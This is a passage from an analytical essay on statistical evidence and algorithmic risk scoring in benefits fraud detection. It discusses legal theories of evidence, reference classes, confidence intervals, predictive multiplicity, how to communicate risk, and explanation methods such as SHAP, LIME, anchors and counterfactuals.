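Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that good evidence has a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the bus was blue, its colour helped to cause the witness's report. The company's share of the traffic existed before the accident and would have been the same without it. Thomson required the connection to be "appropriate", but it is hard to say what that means. If the rodeo spectator did sneak in, he helped to make the number of gatecrashers 501, so even that figure has a causal connection to what he did. A critic can also ask why courts should care about causes if that doesn't make their verdicts more accurate.

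David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the difference lies in *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive when we probably would not have it if the conclusion were false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably not have called it blue, but Blue Bus would still have run 80% of the traffic. The usual objection uses Ernest Sosa's example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of an apartment block and concludes that it is now in the basement. Her belief is reasonable but not sensitive, because she would have believed the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also doubt that courts should accept more mistakes merely to have sensitive evidence, and they rely on an argument about incentives instead. If a court will fine every spectator because of the attendance figures, nobody has a reason to pay at the gate.

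Martin Smith's explanation, developed since 2010, is that good evidence gives *normic support*. This means that more explanation is needed if the evidence is true but the conclusion is false than if both are true. If a witness says a bus was blue but it was red, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie, whereas nothing has to go wrong for a bus to be red when 80% of buses are blue.

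DNA evidence is a difficult case for Smith. Suppose the police search a database and find one person whose profile matches a crime scene, and only one person in several million has that profile. A coincidental match would be very unlikely, but nothing need have gone wrong to produce it. On Smith's account, a court should therefore refuse to convict on the match alone, though it might convict on the word of a much less reliable eyewitness. Smith has been willing to accept this, but in 2017 the English Court of Appeal held that a jury may consider a case that rests only on DNA from an object left at the scene. Thomson's account allows the match to count because the culprit's presence would have caused it, and the sensitivity account allows it because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched.

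The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejected the distinction they were all trying to explain, arguing that all evidence is statistical. We believe the witness because people who see a bus from that distance and in that light usually get its colour right, which is a generalisation about other witnesses. Her evidence is still statistical even though nobody has worked out the figure. This is a strong challenge, because a court that rejects a 95% statistic and accepts an 80% witness will make more mistakes.

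Schauer is right that we need generalisations to believe any witness. But they only help us decide how far to believe the witness's report about this particular bus, and the company's share of the traffic comes with no such report. This is also why a lawyer can cross-examine the witness about where she was standing but has nothing similar to ask about the traffic figure.

### Ms A before and after the wage record

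Before the caseworker opens the file, the office has Ms A's score of 97, the 30% rate for her band and the inputs to the model. Thomson would ask whether an error in the claim could have caused any of these. It might have caused the late forms, if Ms A was putting off questions about her earnings, but it is unlikely to have caused her household type. The score more clearly fails the sensitivity test, because if her claim were correct, she would probably have moved just as often and lived in the same household, so her score would probably have been much the same. The score doesn't give normic support either, because none of the 280 flagged claims that turn out to be correct needs a special explanation. If the neighbouring office's model uses the same kind of inputs, its scores fail for the same reasons, even though 95% of its flagged claims are wrong.

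The wage record passes all three tests. If Ms A earned the wages, her work caused the employer to report them. If she had earned nothing, there would probably be no record under her name. If there is a record even though she earned nothing, the caseworker can look for what went wrong, such as confusion with a namesake, a mistyped insurance number or an employer who reported the wrong person.

However, the record is evidence only about Ms A's earnings. The caseworker has to read the claim form to find out whether she declared them, and neither document shows that she hid them on purpose. Schauer's point still applies, because the caseworker should trust the record only as far as such records are usually accurate. If the office matched wages to claimants by name alone, and one match in three was wrong, the record would be much weaker evidence.

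### Justifying the system instead

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk thinks the debate concentrates too much on individual decisions. A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone which changes to the inputs would have changed the result. Its defenders say it gives people power by showing them how to get what they want. Pamuk argues that it also gives the state power over them. She imagines a child protection agency telling parents what they must change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents can't judge whether the advice makes sense, yet they have little choice but to follow it. By complying, they also make the model more accurate and so harder to reform.

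Pamuk thinks publishing the details of the model doesn't solve the problem, because most people need experts to interpret them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a model that scores the risk of child maltreatment. Researchers studied the model and disagreed about whether it was biased, but officials never publicly defended its goals and trade-offs to the families it affected most.

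Pamuk's alternative is a *system-level justification*. Officials would have to explain what a system is meant to achieve, how its developers trained it to do that, how well they trained it, and who gains and loses from it. They would explain this in public, where people could dispute their aims as well as their methods. She cites the formula that the British government used in 2020 to predict exam grades after it cancelled A-levels, the main school-leaving exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and preserve past averages. This explanation let people connect the unequal results to decisions by particular officials. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

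Pamuk uses this case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the formula, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, so she thinks it would have met his standards. People still thought it was unfair because it favoured private schools over state schools. Her example supports the view that following proper procedures is not enough, but it doesn't show that individual students could do without reasons for their own grades.

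Her main recent example is "Catch and Revoke", which US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. The State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students whose posts appeared to show it. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government at first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It gave the students no evidence and did not explain how it was using the tool, so outsiders could not tell how many revocations had begun with it.

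Pamuk compares what three kinds of explanation would reveal. A counterfactual explanation might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. Other students would then learn what not to say, but not whether the policy was justified. A list of the phrases that most affected the score might include verses from the Quran, but the public still wouldn't know whether this showed bias. A system-level justification would explain how the developers defined "terrorist" and "antisemitic", whose posts they used as examples, and whether the tool affected some nationalities more than others. It would also show how officials weighed the harm of wrongly revoking a visa against the harm of missing a supporter of terrorism.

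These are the right questions to ask about the policy, but the answers may not help a student who has already lost her visa. The tool may have matched her to someone else's account, or she may have quoted a slogan to criticise it. Information about the training data wouldn't reveal either mistake. She needs to see the post, its date and the account it came from. Pamuk wants citizens to hold officials to account, but a foreign student can't vote, so she would have to hope that enough Americans objected on her behalf. Pamuk also says that political accountability should supplement challenges in court, but the student can hardly prepare a case without knowing what she is supposed to have written.

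Pamuk's objection to counterfactual explanations doesn't apply to showing people the evidence against them. If the office shows Ms A the wage record, it isn't telling her how to live, and she can dispute the record without accepting anything about the model. Huang and Grote make a related complaint that proposals to judge models only by their effects on society leave out the individual's agency.

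### Attention, money and blame

Vredenburgh argues that what decision-makers owe people depends on what is at stake. When a high-stakes decision imposes harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she rules out opaque procedures that give them no chance to learn how to comply. She is more flexible about benefits such as jobs, where a single rejection usually matters less. Employers might have to explain their decisions only once there is evidence of unfairness. Punishment needs the most justification, because it is legitimate only if people could have avoided it by following the rules.

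Choosing which files to open requires much less justification. The office makes no claim about what Ms A has done when it decides to read her file, so her score is reason enough. It still owes the public a justification of the kind Pamuk describes, because small burdens add up. It may be unfair to check the claims of people in temporary housing every year and never check those of homeowners, even though each check is harmless. The office must also do no more than check, unlike the Dutch authority, whose selection model held up new applicants' first payments.

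Taking money from people without blaming them is an intermediate case, and courts have occasionally done it on statistics alone. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken while pregnant, which the women blamed for their illnesses. Although they could not find out which company had made the pills, the California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share. All of those companies had sold the drug. A benefits office could not use the same reasoning to charge each of its 400 flagged claimants 30% of a typical overpayment, because 280 of them owe nothing.

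An accusation is a statement about what one person did, so the evidence for it must include something about what that person did. This holds for the neighbouring office too, even though 95% of the claims in its top band are wrong. Requiring such evidence should be only a small burden on that office. If its figure is right, a caseworker who opens those files should find a specific error in most of them, and the files without one are likely to include the people the office would have falsely accused based on the score alone.

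## How sure can a score make anyone about one person, and how should that be said?

A 30% rate of wrong claims is a good enough reason to open Ms A's file, but not to accuse her of anything. Both conclusions assume that 30% is the right rate to use for her. The office got that figure by counting the wrong claims among the 400 it flagged, including Ms A's. But she also belongs to many other groups, and the office could have counted the wrong claims in one of those instead.

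### Which group should the office count?

Ms A moved twice in the past year. Suppose 100 of the flagged claims came from people who had also moved twice that year, and 45 of these were wrong. Suppose also that 160 of the flagged claims came from people with her type of household, and 32 of these were wrong. Forty claims, including hers, are in both groups.

| Group that includes Ms A | Claims | Wrong | Rate |
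|---|---|---|---|
| All scored claims | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Flagged claims | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Flagged, moved twice | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Flagged, same household type | 160 | 32 | 20% |
| Flagged, both | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Every rate in the table is true of a group she belongs to. A *reference class* is the group of similar people whose outcomes a probability summarises. The *reference class problem* is that one person can belong to several such groups with different rates. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, adapt a definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which the problem arises when neither of two groups contains the other. The people who moved twice and the people in her type of household are two such groups.

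When one group does lie inside another, the traditional advice, which goes back to Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest group with reliable figures. For Ms A that would be the 40 claims that match hers on both counts. But the office could narrow the group further by also requiring late forms, which would leave perhaps five claims, or by requiring everything on file to match, which would leave only hers.

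Choosing the wrong group can be insulting as well as inaccurate. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so she may have been relying on a real statistical pattern. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and she could see that he wasn't wearing one.

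The problem also affects people who define probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. They might ask what odds a well-informed official would accept on Ms A's claim, but the official would still have to decide which facts about her to consider and which past claims resemble hers. Hájek concluded in 2007 that a probability is always relative to something. On that view, "the probability that Ms A's claim is wrong" is incomplete in the same way as "the distance to Leeds" without a starting point.

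Two well-calibrated models can give the same person different probabilities, so calibration alone can't determine which group the office should use. Suppose one model gives a 45% probability of a wrong claim to flagged claimants who moved twice and 25% to the other flagged claimants. A second model gives 20% to those in Ms A's type of household and 37% to the rest. Both are well calibrated because, in each group, the stated probability matches the share of claims that turned out to be wrong. Ms A, who moved twice, gets 45% from the first model and 20% from the second.

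Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers how much a stricter test would help. The test requires forecasts to match the results in every subgroup that the available information can define. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall but fails this test, because her forecasts are badly wrong for the odd-numbered days. Both of the imaginary models also fail. The one that looks only at moves, for instance, predicts 48 wrong claims among the 160 from Ms A's type of household, where there were 32.

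Dawid shows that if two sets of forecasts use the same information and both pass the strict test, they must get closer to each other as cases accumulate. This is the nearest anyone comes to a correct probability for each person, but the result holds only in an infinite run of cases, so changing the forecast for Ms A alone would not make a set of forecasts fail. No method can guarantee forecasts that pass, and new information changes the right forecasts. Dawid writes that "there are no such things" as people's objective individual risks, and so advises against judging forecasts by how close they come to them.

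### What the intervals describe

The office could also ask how precisely it knows the 30%. The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. One such method, published by Edwin Wilson in 1927, uses the observed rate *r*, the number of cases *n* and a constant *z*, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

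For 120 wrong claims out of 400, this gives an interval of about 26% to 35%. For 12 wrong claims out of the 40 most like Ms A's, it gives about 18% to 45%. The counts are exact, but the intervals are for the rate the office would find if it went on flagging claims of the same kind. If the office uses the smaller group, it gets a closer match to Ms A but a less precise estimate of the group's rate.

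Neither interval is a range for Ms A herself. If the office had checked 40,000 flagged claims and found the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 29.6% and 30.5%, but the office would know no more about her claim.

Researchers on violence risk have argued over this point for years. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) uses scores to sort offenders into nine categories. In the data used to develop it, 41 of the 116 people in the fifth category, or 35%, committed another violent act. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke used Wilson's formula to put this group's rate between 27% and 44%. They then set *n* to 1, got a range of 3% to 91%, and presented it as the margin of error for one person. They concluded that the test was "virtually meaningless" for individuals. The same calculation would give Ms A a range of 2% to 90%.

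Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reject the calculation. Wilson's formula needs a count of real outcomes, and for one person that count can only be 0 or 1, not 0.35. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples. With one case and a true risk of 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time. The formula also estimates the rate for a group, whatever the value of *n*.

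They also argue that no better formula could produce an interval for one person. In one imaginary population, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In another, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the other 40% never will. If researchers pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. The probabilities match however many people the researchers pick, as long as they observe each person only once. To tell the populations apart, they would have to observe the same people repeatedly, as doctors can with migraine patients. So with this kind of data, there is no interval for one person, rather than an extremely wide one as Hart and colleagues thought.

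Imrey and Dawid distinguish *individualized* risk, the rate among people who share someone's recorded characteristics, from *individual* risk, which would belong to that person alone. Risk tools produce only individualized risk. Phrases like "her risk" blur the difference because they make the group's rate sound like a fact about her.

Benefit claims resemble the population whose outcomes are certain, because Ms A's claim is already correct or wrong when the model scores it. The 30% reflects what the office has not yet found out. A parole board, by contrast, has to predict what a prisoner will do. Dawid's account allows for probabilities in both cases, since it treats them as relative to what the forecaster knows. He adds that a forecaster should use better information when it is available and not settle for a cruder average. The caseworker can get better information by opening Ms A's file.

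Group rates can still be useful in decisions about one person. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, illustrates this with two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. The jars contain different proportions of pennies from the Denver mint, and the results of their 618 draws match the VRAG data exactly. After seeing 19 Denver pennies in 111 draws from one jar, a sister can sensibly value a ticket that pays $1 for a Denver penny at about 17 cents. She would be foolish to ignore the earlier draws just because she cannot predict the next one. Mossman argues that people assess risks to decide what to do when the outcome is uncertain, and that Hart and colleagues mistook this for an attempt to predict the outcome.

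Mossman is right about the sisters, and the office is in much the same position when it chooses which files to open. Both make many decisions with small stakes, and their errors tend to even out. But if the office stopped payments on the basis of the rate, its errors would not even out for Ms A, because she has only one claim and would bear the whole loss from a mistake about it.

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the figure to a genetics company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that she was right to treat the figure as her own risk, provided we remember that it depends on a model and that people constructed it rather than discovered it. The paper also suggests that we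 should generally justify policies rather than single actions. That works well for a policy of reading every flagged file, but someone deciding whether to stop a payment can usually consult better evidence than the policy's average.

### When equally good models disagree

The developers of the office's model could easily have built another by cleaning the data differently, changing a setting or starting the training from a different random number. Such models can be about equally accurate overall and still flag different people, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. They call a collection of these models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

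*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single medical model leaves some patients with predictions that depend on a random number. This disagreement between equally accurate models, called predictive multiplicity, is different from inaccuracy, since ten models can agree about a patient and all be wrong. But it makes a single prediction hard to defend. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that researchers in 2022 described the result as a "crisis of justifiability". A lender, for example, can hardly tell an applicant that her rejection was objective if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

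Suppose the developers build ten equally good models in this way, and six of them flag Ms A while four do not. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a theorem about such cases. In the notation used earlier, *d(x)* is the decision that her true features warrant and *d̂(x)* is the decision a model produces. The theorem states that

P(*d̂(x)* ≠ *d(x)*) ≥ min{P(*d̂(x)* = 1), P(*d̂(x)* = 0)}

If her features warrant a flag, the four models that didn't flag her are wrong. If they don't, the six that did are wrong. So at least four of the ten models are wrong about her, though nobody knows which. If the office picked its model at random, the estimated chance that it picked one that is wrong about her is at least 0.4.

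The theorem assumes that the office has recorded her features correctly. It also assumes that the model in use and the ten alternatives are random draws from the same selection process, and that nobody has a good reason to think the one in use is better. If the developers chose it because it did better on recent claims, the bound may not apply. "Wrong" means only that the model put her on the wrong side of the threshold given her features. Her claim could still be correct even if a flag was warranted.

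The 0.4 is a probability across all the models the office might have ended up with, not the chance that the flag she received was a mistake. If her features do warrant a flag, the model that flagged her was right, although four others would have missed her. The theorem shows that the process is unreliable for people like Ms A, which is a good reason to look at her file before doing anything else. Ten models give only a rough estimate. By Wilson's formula, the share of all such models that would not flag her could plausibly be from 17% to 69%.

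In 2020 Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how common this kind of disagreement is in American data on reoffending. They reported that choosing a different model with accuracy within one percentage point of the best could change the prediction for 44% of people. That figure includes everyone whom at least one of the models would classify differently, so the models may mostly agree about many of them.

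A newer study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), is more reassuring. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo assembled records of about 17,500 releases, 39% of which ended in a return to prison for a new offence, and looked for many models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. The models agreed on individual prisoners substantially more often than in the theoretical worst case. But the models were all simple scoring systems of one type, and a more varied set might have disagreed more.

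Roth and Tolbert give a reason to expect that large disagreements between models can be fixed. If two models give very different probabilities to a large group of people, someone can count the outcomes, show that at least one model is inaccurate, and correct it. The two imaginary models that gave Ms A 45% and 20% disagree in this way about all 40 of the claims most like hers. But 12 of those 40 claims were wrong, which is compatible with either figure, so the office would need more cases to correct the models using this group alone. The method also cannot settle one person's probability, as Roth and Tolbert acknowledge.

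It also leaves disagreement that matters a great deal to people near the threshold. One model might put Ms A just above the cut-off and another just below. The two probabilities are almost the same, but only the first leads to a flag. Freiesleben and colleagues note that multiplicity is high both in this situation and when the models' estimates are far apart. If six out of ten models flag someone, the office should therefore look at the probabilities too.

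Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the equally good models assigns. Under that rule, Ms A would not be flagged, and the office would miss more wrong claims. That seems a serious drawback when a flag leads only to someone reading a file, but an acceptable one if the flag delays a payment. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) instead propose that developers measure how much the models disagree about each person and make the result available to the organisation using the system. They argue that the EU's AI Act supports this, and that retraining a model several times can be enough to find the disagreements.

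### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two benefits offices both report a 30% chance that a claim is wrong. One found 120 wrong claims among 400, and the other found 3 among 10. The second office has much less reason to be confident in its figure, because its interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

The difference matters when people can look for more evidence before acting, as benefits offices nearly always can, because a figure based on ten claims could change a lot after ten more. It hardly matters for a single bet that someone has to make at once. A gambler with nothing else to go on might pay about 30 cents in either case for a ticket that pays $1 if it wins.

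Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, separates how likely something is from how confident the analyst is in that judgment. Confidence depends on the reasoning and on the quantity and quality of the sources. The 2015 directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". President Obama's remark that the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound was "still a 55/45 situation", one of Dawid's examples, expresses only a likelihood, so a listener cannot tell whether the 55 came from several good sources or from one doubtful one.

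The office has checked plenty of flagged claims, so it knows the 30% rate for Ms A's group fairly well. It knows much less about whether that rate fits her, because the rates for her other groups range from 20% to 45% and the ten models disagree. An interval of 26% to 35% doesn't account for the uncertainty about whether the rate fits her, or for bad records or a change in the rules since the office counted.

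*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2021, includes a principle called "knowledge limits", under which a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. The report's example is a program that identifies birds. The program should report that it found no bird if a user submits a photograph of an apple, and that it cannot identify the species if the bird in the photograph is blurred.

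The office could apply the same principle by having its system withhold a score when a household type never appeared in the training data, or mark scores close to the cut-off. But these checks can only detect problems that show up in the system's inputs. They would not reveal, for example, if Ms A was in hospital when her forms were due. Somebody who knows how the office works has to write down what the model leaves out.

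### Ranks, percentages, counts and labels

A rank, such as Ms A's 97, is the least informative way to report risk. If claimants became much more careful and only 20 claims in 10,000 were wrong, she could still score 97. Ranks are useful for deciding which files to read first, but they don't show how many of those files will contain an error.

A percentage is better, but people may not know what it is a percentage of. Dawid describes a 2005 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Forecasters mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three out of ten cases. Several people in Berlin and New York thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Amsterdam thought it described how much rain would fall.

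Ms A could misread her 30% in similar ways, as the share of her benefit that is wrong or the share of caseworkers who doubt her. Reporting that six out of ten models flagged her could also mislead, because it looks like a 60% chance that her claim is wrong. Dawid quotes a typical professional report, produced by a program called COVR, which estimates a named person's likelihood of violence as between 20% and 32%. Imrey and Dawid argue that such a range can describe only people with similar results, but the wording makes it sound like a measurement of the person.

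Counts help because they show which group the figure describes. A reader can hardly take "Of 400 claims flagged in this way, 120 were wrong" as a statement about Ms A alone. But counts can also make a risk seem larger. Cen and colleagues note that people take "7 out of 10" as more likely than "70 percent". In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor found a similar effect among clinicians deciding whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

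Which outcome the writer mentions also matters. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John reported in 2011 that people playing the role of judges were more willing to detain a patient described as having a 26% chance of violence than one described as having a 74% chance of no violence, although the risk is the same. An office can reduce both effects by giving both counts, 120 wrong and 280 correct, with the percentage beside them.

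Labels such as "high" are the easiest to misunderstand. Partnership on AI gives the example of a Colorado pretrial tool whose lowest category covered scores from 0 to 17 and whose highest covered 51 to 82. In the highest category, 51% of defendants came to court as required. Even official definitions of "likely" differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for a probability of at least 66%, and Directive 203 uses it for 55% to 80%, so a 60% chance is "likely" only under the directive. A 30% chance is "unlikely" under the directive, so the office that called Ms A "high risk" could accurately have told her that her claim was unlikely to be wrong.

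### A confidence statement for Ms A

The office should give the caseworker a short statement with the flag, keep a copy for any reviewer, and show it to Ms A if she asks. The statement should include the rate and its source, the number of cases and the period they cover, what information the model lacks, and when the figure would not apply. Cen and colleagues recommend including much of this in the specifications that come with such tools, along with an alert whenever someone alters the tool. A general warning that scores describe groups, like the one the Wisconsin Supreme Court required in *State v. Loomis* (2016), would not show the caseworker how many flagged claims turn out to be correct.

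The office cannot take the rate from Ms A's own batch, because it has not finished checking those claims when the caseworker opens her file. It has to use an earlier batch and assume that little has changed. If the previous year's claims produced the same counts, the statement could read:

> The model placed this claim among the 400 highest-scoring of 10,000. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it flagged 400 claims in the same way. Caseworkers checked all of them against documents and found 120 wrong (30%) and 280 correct (70%), so a claim flagged this way is more likely to be correct than wrong. If we kept flagging claims like these, we would expect between 26% and 35% to be wrong. We have high confidence in this rate for flagged claims as a group, because caseworkers checked every one. We have low confidence that it fits this particular claim, because only 40 of the 400 closely resembled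 it and four out of ten equally accurate models did not flag it. The model used changes of address, late forms and household type. It had no information about earnings, illness or why a form was late, and its score does not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake. The 30% is not a reliable guide if any of the recorded dates is wrong, if the benefit rules or the model have changed since March 2026, or once you have seen other evidence about the claim, such as a wage record.

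## What do the standard explanation methods show about one person's score?

The confidence statement lists the inputs the model used for Ms A, but not how much each contributed to her score. With some models, anyone with the right training can work this out from the formula. Górski gives the example of logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Larger models are too complicated for this, so developers usually explain them by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. The best-known methods are Shapley values, LIME, anchors and counterfactual explanations. Each can be used to answer a different question about the model, but none tests whether Ms A's claim is wrong.

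### Dividing the score among the inputs

A *feature attribution* is an explanation that divides a score among the inputs that produced it. The most common kind uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among players who cooperate in a game. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them into SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), credit scoring researchers mostly study SHAP and LIME. Lenders can also use attributions to choose *reason codes*, the short standard phrases that name the factors behind a low score.

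Suppose the model puts the probability that Ms A's claim is wrong at 0.30, compared with 0.02 for a typical claim with no changes of address and no late forms. For simplicity, suppose also that her household type makes no difference. We want to know how much of the 0.28 gap to attribute to her address changes and how much to her late forms. Giving the typical claim only her address changes raises the model's estimate to 0.10, and giving it only her late forms raises it to 0.06.

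How much her address changes raise the estimate depends on whether we add them before or after her late forms. If they come first, they raise it by 0.08, from 0.02 to 0.10. If they come second, they raise it by 0.24, from 0.06 to 0.30. Their Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.16. Her late forms add 0.04 if they come first and 0.20 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.12. The two values add up to 0.28, the full increase from 0.02 to 0.30.

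For an input *j* among *n* inputs, the general formula is:

*φⱼ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, including the empty set. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* have Ms A's values and the rest have values from the comparison claims. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. Two inputs give four combinations to calculate, but 17 inputs give 131,072, so SHAP software uses approximations.

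Without the address changes, Ms A's estimate would be 0.06, but a caseworker who sees their share of 0.16 might think it would be 0.14. On their own, the address changes add 0.08 and the other input adds 0.04. The remaining 0.16 of the 0.28 appears only when a claim has both, and Shapley's method splits it equally between them.

The shares also depend on what Ms A's claim is compared with. She might reasonably ask why the model flagged her claim and not one just under the threshold. Suppose claims just under the threshold typically have one change of address and one late form, and the model scores them at 0.12.

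| What we take from Ms A's claim | Starting from a typical claim | Starting from a claim just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Address changes | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Late forms | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Shapley value of address changes** | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| **Shapley value of late forms** | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Her late forms now have the larger share, although neither the model nor her claim has changed. Both calculations are correct, but one explains why her estimate is higher than a typical claimant's, and the other explains why it is higher than the estimates of people who were almost flagged. If the office's letter gave "the main reason" for her score without naming the comparison, it could truthfully name either input.

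An input with a tiny share can still have mattered to the decision. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. One input, the loan grade, is a rating that already takes past defaults into account, so the model made little direct use of past defaults, which ranked 16th of 17 inputs by SHAP. A rejection letter that listed only the top few inputs would not mention an old default, even if it caused the poor grade. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a letter may mislead about the decision even though it describes the model accurately.

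Shapley values can help the caseworker decide what to check. If the late forms account for much of the score, she should find out when they arrived before relying on the flag. But a share of 0.12 is not evidence that the forms were late, or that lateness has anything to do with what Ms A is entitled to, so the office can't use that share as a reason for stopping Ms A's benefit.

### Slopes and sufficient conditions

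Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It approximates a complicated model near one case with a much simpler one. For Ms A, the software would generate many claims that differ slightly from hers, run the model on each, and fit the formula *g*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … to the results, counting the most similar claims most heavily. Each weight *w* shows how much the model's output changes near her claim when one input rises by one unit. If the weight for late forms were 0.05, one more late form would add about five percentage points to her score.

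LIME's answer depends on how much the invented claims differ from hers. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the user also has to choose how many inputs the simple formula includes, and it found LIME less stable than SHAP in its tests. LIME is probably most useful to developers. If they learned that sending forms later lowered some people's scores, they would have good reason to look for a fault in the data. LIME is less useful to a caseworker who doubts a date on a claim, because correcting the date and running the model again would tell the caseworker more.

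The same three researchers proposed anchors in 2018. An *anchor* is a set of conditions that is enough to keep the model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases, whatever the other inputs are. For Ms A, it might be "at least two changes of address and at least one late form". An anchor's *precision* is the share of similar cases meeting its conditions that get the same decision. If this one had a precision of 98%, the model would flag 98 out of 100 similar claims that met both conditions.

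High precision means that the model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a simple model on German credit records and found an anchor with two conditions, one about the applicant's checking account and the other a loan term of more than 31 months. The model rejected all 83 applicants in its training data who met both conditions, so the precision was 100%. But the applicant whose rejection this anchor explained was a good credit risk, according to the records.

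An anchor can contribute more to a justification than a list of weights, because the office can ask whether it would defend the same conditions as a policy. It could probably defend opening the file of anyone who has moved twice and sent a form late, but hardly stopping their benefit. The anchor also shows Ms A which facts are worth disputing, since the conditions don't apply to her if, for example, she has moved only once.

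### What would have changed the result

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for counterfactual explanations in 2017. Software usually produces them by searching for a case that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. Ms A has at least two. The model would have put her claim at 0.10 if all her forms had been on time, or at 0.06 if she had not moved, and would not have flagged it in either case. Each change would have been enough, so neither is the only reason for the flag.

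Counterfactual explanations usually don't account for how one input affects another. Ms A's forms may have been late because the office posted them to her old address, in which case both inputs would have been different if she hadn't moved. Huang and Grote similarly mention that income affects savings. This is mainly a problem for recourse, because a person who follows the advice may change more than she intended, or find she can't make the change.

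According to Huang and Grote, how much these explanations help people contest a decision depends on what has gone wrong. The right counterfactual can be strong evidence of discrimination. Suppose Kenji learns that he would have got a job if he had been white and everything else had been the same. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to use this to demand a review, even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got him the job.

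Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. Changing only a woman's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would have got her an interview. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of changes as well as single ones. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 possibilities to test in total.

The model may also have learned a pattern that is right for most people but doesn't fit this person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would predict a low risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is sensible. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern to dispute, but he will see the mistake only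 if he knows enough about iron.

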